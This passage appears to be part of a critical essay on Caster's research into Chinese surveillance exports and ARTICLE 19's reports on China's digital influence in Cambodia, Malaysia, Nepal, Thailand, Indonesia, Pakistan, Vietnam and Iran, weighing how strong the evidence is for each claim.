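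In his second chapter, he applied the argument of his Guardian article to technology, listing Western companies, universities and investors with links to Chinese surveillance. Thermo Fisher, an American biotechnology company, had stopped selling DNA sequencers in Xinjiang but apparently not in the rest of China. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology had research partnerships with two Chinese AI companies that the US later blacklisted, and it cancelled one of the partnerships in February 2020. Two American public pension funds owned shares in Hikvision, which supplied cameras to some of the camps.

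Caster concluded that those who continued such business had to accept their culpability in the abuses. This is persuasive when applied to a company that sells equipment to the police, but much less so when applied to a pension fund with a small shareholding, and he hardly distinguished between the two. The chapter also contains a few errors. For example, he wrongly called China a member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and faulted it for not endorsing the group's AI principles.

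Later research supports his main point about foreign companies and goes further. An Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025) found that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state. *Hardwired Repression* (2026), by the American research group C4ADS, examined the role of data centres in the Uyghur region, which store and process the data that the authorities collect. C4ADS found that the surveillance system still required compatibility with American technology.

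Caster's remedies were mostly legal. He wanted companies to assess how their products affected human rights and to disclose their work for governments. He also wanted a human to hear appeals when software contributed to a decision to jail, detain or deport someone. He was less clear about whether this required new laws. At one point he called for legislation on algorithmic bias, but he ended by suggesting that new rules might be largely unnecessary if governments applied existing human rights law better.

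He also saw uses for technology in his own field. Shawn Zhang, a law student in Canada, had used public satellite images to locate internment camps in Xinjiang while China was still denying they existed. Caster joined ARTICLE 19 three months after the volume came out, according to The Org. He had cited the organization's work on shutdowns and surveillance in the volume.

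## Research on China's digital influence at ARTICLE 19

Exports of Chinese surveillance technology were one of several themes in Caster's 2020 chapters. They became his main subject at ARTICLE 19, which published reports on China's digital influence abroad in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The argument in all three is that equipment, laws and institutions spread together, so anyone who tracks only the equipment will miss much of China's influence.

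### Posts and outlets

Caster joined ARTICLE 19 as Asia Digital Programme Manager, in January 2021 according to The Org. He still had that title in 2024, when ARTICLE 19 quoted him in its launch statement for the first report. By April 2025 he was Head of the Global China Programme, according to an interview on the website Global Voices, *How China's model of internet censorship is getting traction in Asia* (Noubel, 2025). His own 2026 essay, written in March or later, gives the same title, but his contributor page at Tech Policy Press still lists the old one.

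He has written for Tech Policy Press and given interviews to Global Voices and the broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL). He wrote the 2026 essay for the International Forum for Democratic Studies, which is part of the National Endowment for Democracy, the American foundation that once helped fund China Action.

Caster was lead author of the report on Iran. ARTICLE 19 published the two reports on Asia under its own name, and he spoke publicly about both, joined by his colleague Liu I-Chen for the second.

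### Why equipment is only part of it

China's main planning agency introduced the Digital Silk Road in 2015 as part of the Belt and Road Initiative. ARTICLE 19's *The Digital Silk Road* (2024) treats it as a label for many changing policies rather than a single programme. It covers undersea cables, 5G networks, satellites, data centres and payment apps, as well as training for foreign officials and agreements on technical standards. In October 2023 Xi Jinping said he wanted fewer huge construction projects and more that were "small yet smart", which ARTICLE 19 took to mean more digital ones.

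Cyber sovereignty, the doctrine that accompanies the equipment, holds that each state may control the internet within its borders as it sees fit. China set it out in a 2010 white paper and turned it into detailed duties in its 2017 Cybersecurity Law. Network operators must check users' real names, keep logs for at least six months and give "technical support" to the police and state security. Operators of critical systems must store important data inside China. The law also provides a legal basis for cutting off networks.

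Network operators can use equipment that inspects internet traffic to find viruses or manage congestion. The same equipment becomes a tool of censorship when the law requires every operator to install it and a government agency can tell them what to block. Caster therefore wants researchers to follow training courses and cooperation agreements as closely as shipments of cameras. These agreements often include training. In 2022, for example, Malaysia's communications ministry signed one with China that covered cybersecurity policy and standards as well as training.

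ARTICLE 19 goes further and says that a government that partners with a Chinese technology company is effectively partnering with the Communist Party. It cites the spread of Party organisations inside private business, which nearly 93% of China's 500 largest companies had by 2018, and a 2017 law that requires all organisations to help with intelligence work. This is good evidence that the Party could force a company to hand over foreign users' data, but not that any particular company has done so. ARTICLE 19 also considers it "plausible" that China would pass such data to friendly authoritarian governments or use it in influence operations, but says only that nobody can rule this out without more transparency.

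### Seven Asian countries

For the 2024 report, ARTICLE 19 collected media reports on four countries and checked them with local civil society experts, some of whom spoke anonymously. The report's clearest example is Cambodia, where a decree of February 2021 orders telecommunications companies to send internet traffic through a National Internet Gateway. There the government can monitor traffic and cut connections it considers harmful to security, morality or national income, among other things. Officials can keep the traffic data for a year.

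The former head of the Cambodian Centre for Human Rights said the gateway mirrored China's. The government replied that it had studied several countries' systems, but did not name them or disclose who would build the gateway. Local experts believed the builder was Huawei or ZTE. ARTICLE 19 could only speculate about where the ministry got the idea.

Malaysia's parliament passed a Cybersecurity Bill in April 2024 that gives officials search and seizure powers without independent review. ARTICLE 19 thought the bill resembled Chinese law but found no sign of a direct link during the drafting.

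Nepal's cabinet approved a policy in September 2023 that proposes a national internet gateway and a government-owned intranet. The evidence of Chinese pressure in Nepal is much stronger on the treatment of Tibetan refugees and those who report on them. In 2019, after complaints from the Chinese embassy, the government investigated three state media journalists who had written about the Dalai Lama. A member of the investigating committee told Radio Free Asia that Nepal's relationship with China would guide the investigation. That comes close to admitting Chinese influence, but the embassy's pressure did not depend on Chinese network equipment.

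Thailand has worked with Huawei and ZTE on its 5G networks, and Chinese companies wholly or partly own more than half of its eight undersea cables. ARTICLE 19 found that China had supplied "tools and templates" for digital repression. It also acknowledged that Thailand's democracy began to decline before the Digital Silk Road, and that Thailand had bought Pegasus, an Israeli spyware, to use against human rights defenders.

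The second report, ARTICLE 19 (2025), focuses on cybersecurity rules in Indonesia, Pakistan and Vietnam. It describes Indonesia as having moved towards cyber sovereignty through technical exchanges and cooperation agreements with China. Pakistan has developed a China-style firewall and uses surveillance technology from Huawei and other Chinese companies. Vietnam wrote real-name registration and strict content moderation into its cybersecurity laws. In June 2018, tens of thousands of Vietnamese protested against a plan for special economic zones and a cybersecurity law closely modelled on China's, but the law took effect the following January.

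ARTICLE 19 offers Taiwan as a better, though imperfect, model, partly because Taiwan separates protecting critical infrastructure from regulating content. China's internet regulator does both, and in December 2024 its director was also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. Cambodia's draft cybersecurity law blurs the distinction by counting the media as critical infrastructure, and Malaysia's bill does so by counting "communications". Under such definitions, officials could use powers meant for power stations and telephone networks against a newspaper.

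ARTICLE 19 chose the three countries in its 2025 report to show how Chinese models spread. These cases can show how the influence works but not how common it is, because the selection would leave out a country that bought Chinese equipment without tightening control of its internet.

### Iran: what China supplied

Nationwide protests began in Iran in late December 2025. The authorities killed thousands of people, or tens of thousands by the estimates Caster cites. They began interfering with networks across the country on 8 January 2026, and by 11 January widespread disruption to internet and phone services was also affecting banks, hospitals and emergency services. ARTICLE 19 released its report, *Tightening the Net: China's Infrastructure of Oppression in Iran*, on 9 February.

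The best-documented transfer is a contract that ZTE signed in December 2010 with the Telecommunications Company of Iran, which had a near monopoly on landlines and carried much of the country's internet traffic. The contract was worth 98.6 million euros (US$130.6 million), according to Iran International's *Leaked Document Reveals Iran's Multiple Telecom Deals With China*. Only part of that sum paid for a surveillance system, which Caster describes as capable of deep packet inspection, a technique for examining the content of internet traffic.

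According to the US Department of Justice's *Factual Resume*, a court document, ZTE broke US sanctions from January 2010 to March 2016 by having American goods shipped to Iran, and its most senior managers designed a scheme to avoid detection. This is strong evidence of what ZTE sold and how hard it worked to hide the sales, but it does not show that the Chinese government ordered them. There is less evidence about Huawei. Caster writes only that the company "sought" similar deals with MobinNet, an Iranian broadband provider.

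China and Iran have also made agreements on BeiDou, China's alternative to the American GPS satellite navigation system. They signed a memorandum on transferring the technology in 2015, Iran gained access to military-grade signals in 2021, and in 2025 Iran announced plans to replace GPS with BeiDou entirely. Caster concedes that this is less obviously connected with censorship. The two may be linked because satellite internet terminals use GPS to synchronise with their satellites, so jamming GPS can cut people off. Iran would have less to lose from jamming GPS if its own forces navigated by BeiDou, but this is a possible motive that has not been documented.

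After the report, the government imposed another blackout when war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February. On 23 May Mohammad Sarafraz, a member of Iran's Supreme Council of Cyberspace, told an Iranian newspaper that Chinese hardware for permanently restricting the internet was already in the country. RFE/RL reported his remarks in *Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access* (2026). Under the plan, ordinary Iranians would lose the global internet, and selected users would have closely monitored access. Sarafraz was in a position to know, and he was criticising the blackout, so he had little reason to advertise the government's plans. His statement further supports Caster's view that transfers have continued, although the article does not identify the supplier.

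### Iran: what Caster infers

Iran's National Information Network is a domestic network that the state can filter and control while it restricts access to the outside world. Caster believes China inspired it and probably helped to build it. Asked about China's role, he told RFE/RL in *Chinese Tech Offers Blueprint For Iran's Digital Crackdown, New Report Says* that there was "no smoking gun, per se", because both governments keep such dealings secret. He based his view on context and timing, including the growth of the two countries' internet regulators.

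| Year | China | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | The government publishes its white paper on the internet | Serious work on the National Information Network begins; ZTE signs its contract |
| 2011 | The government sets up the State Internet Information Office | |
| 2012 | | Ali Khamenei, then Supreme Leader, creates the Supreme Council of Cyberspace |
| 2014 | The office becomes a more powerful body chaired by Xi Jinping | |
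| 2018 | The Party raises that body to a commission under its Central Committee | |
| By 2024 | | The council gains new powers over filtering and some quasi-judicial ones |

The entry for 2024 comes from ARTICLE 19's report on the council (2024). Iran's council and China's regulator both oversee filtering, restrict foreign platforms and promote domestic replacements. But Iran created its council two years before Xi took charge of China's regulator, so it cannot have copied the stronger Chinese structure at the start. What happened in 2010 also has another explanation. Both governments had faced mass unrest in 2009, China in Urumqi, the capital of the Uyghur region, and Iran after its disputed presidential election, so each had its own reasons to tighten control.

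Caster has better evidence from the statements of Iranian officials. He told RFE/RL that members of parliament, ministers and regulators had spoken openly about the need to learn from China. In his essay, he adds that past and present members of the council have praised the Chinese model, although he found little public information about direct contact between the two regulators.

He is equally careful about the January shutdown, calling China's direct role in it "unclear". The authorities also disrupted Starlink, the American satellite internet service that many Iranians had used to get round earlier blocks. Caster considers a Russian electronic warfare system the most likely cause. Global Voices' *Iran's digital prison was built with the help of Russians* (2026) gives Russia a central role. Iran's own measures also mattered. According to Iran International's *China's digital playbook helps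 shape Iran's online repression* (2026), a 2025 law made it a crime to possess a satellite terminal, and officers went door to door seizing equipment.

Some of the publicity made stronger claims. In a statement quoted in The Algemeiner's *China Played Key Role in Iran's Digital Crackdown on Protesters, Report Shows* (2026), Caster said that Iran "borrows directly" from China's methods. That is a fair description of what Iranian officials say they want. But the headline gives China a key role in the crackdown itself, which is more than Caster claims in his essay.

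### Who should write the rules

Caster's interest in standards has widened since his 2020 remark about facial recognition at the ITU, and his main concern now is who makes the rules for the internet and AI. China wants only governments to make them, an approach that its foreign minister, Wang Yi, calls "true-multilateralism". Caster defends "multistakeholder" governance, in which companies, academics and civil society groups also have a say. He argues that it promises to be more open and inclusive, especially for people in poorer countries. Without it, governments that censor the internet could write the rules on censorship among themselves.

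China replies that every country should be free to choose its own path and participate as an equal, a case it made in another white paper in 2022. This appeals to smaller countries, most of which had little influence over how the internet developed. But cyber sovereignty protects the choices of governments, so it does nothing for a Cambodian journalist whose government has blocked her website. Caster's legal objection is that freedom of expression and privacy are universal rights, so they apply equally in every country.

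Much of this rule-making is hard for outsiders to follow. By 2019 China had concluded 85 agreements on technical standards with 49 countries, and ARTICLE 19 says most such agreements are not public. It wants governments to publish their contracts with Chinese companies and to commission independent human rights assessments before buying. It also asks democracies to pay for more internet infrastructure abroad, because governments often choose Chinese equipment when it is the most accessible option.

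Caster expects China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization to favour authoritarian governments too. He groups it with the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security bloc, and the World Internet Conference, which China has hosted since 2014. He sees all three as places where authoritarian governments can work together on China's terms. The AI body was still a proposal when he wrote, so he based his forecast on China's record elsewhere.

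He makes the more specific prediction that China could build filtering into its own satellite service and sell other governments a connection that is already censored. A user with a foreign satellite terminal can avoid an ordinary national firewall, which only filters traffic on networks that the state controls. In September 2025 a Chinese space centre launched a prototype firewall for satellite internet that uses AI models to filter content without human direction. Caster admits that China is far behind Starlink in launching satellites, and a prototype does not show that such filtering would work for millions of users. But China's five-year plan of March 2026 gives satellite internet a high priority, so the gap may narrow.

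### Would these governments repress people anyway?

When RFE/RL asked Caster whether Iran really needed tips on how to oppress people, he agreed that such states "don't need encouragement to be authoritarian", but said China increases their ability to repress. A repressive government with weak technology leaves gaps online where people can still organise and record abuses. Better equipment and methods help close those gaps.

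ARTICLE 19 makes a similar concession about Cambodia, saying that China "may not be the principal driver" of the decline in internet freedom. The claim is therefore about how effectively governments repress people rather than their motives for doing so. It is more modest than much of the reports' language and far easier to defend.

Malaysia shows why the distinction matters, because its legal restrictions on online speech did not require Chinese equipment. In 2021 a state agency chose the Swedish company Ericsson over Huawei and ZTE to build the country's 5G network. The same year, the government made it a crime to publish false information about Covid-19. The main law it uses against online speech dates from 1998, 17 years before the Digital Silk Road, and the authorities opened 444 investigations under one section of it between 2020 and January 2023. A proper test would compare similar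 governments that bought different amounts of Chinese technology, which case studies of seven chosen countries cannot do.

ARTICLE 19 calls for stronger export controls and better enforcement of sanctions. Limiting the supply should help if ability is what matters, but ZTE's six years of illegal shipments show how difficult it is to do. Caster told RFE/RL that sanctions had made transfers harder, and that many analysts think Huawei has become more cautious.

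Other specialists doubt that Iran can copy China at all. Ehsan Chitsaz, Iran's deputy communications minister, said at a news conference in May 2026 that a fully domestic internet on the Chinese model was "in no way feasible" because Iran lacks China's huge internal market. The network researcher Aryan Eqbal said that Iranian supporters of tighter controls wanted China's coercion without the economy that pays for it. An official at Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated the direct cost of the spring blackout at up to US$40 million a day.

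Amir Rashidi of the Miaan Group, an American digital security organisation that works on Iran, said Iran was building a much simpler system by adding restrictions to its existing network. He thought this made it cheaper and easier for other authoritarian governments to copy than China's. If he is right, some of the governments Caster worries about may copy Iran rather than China.
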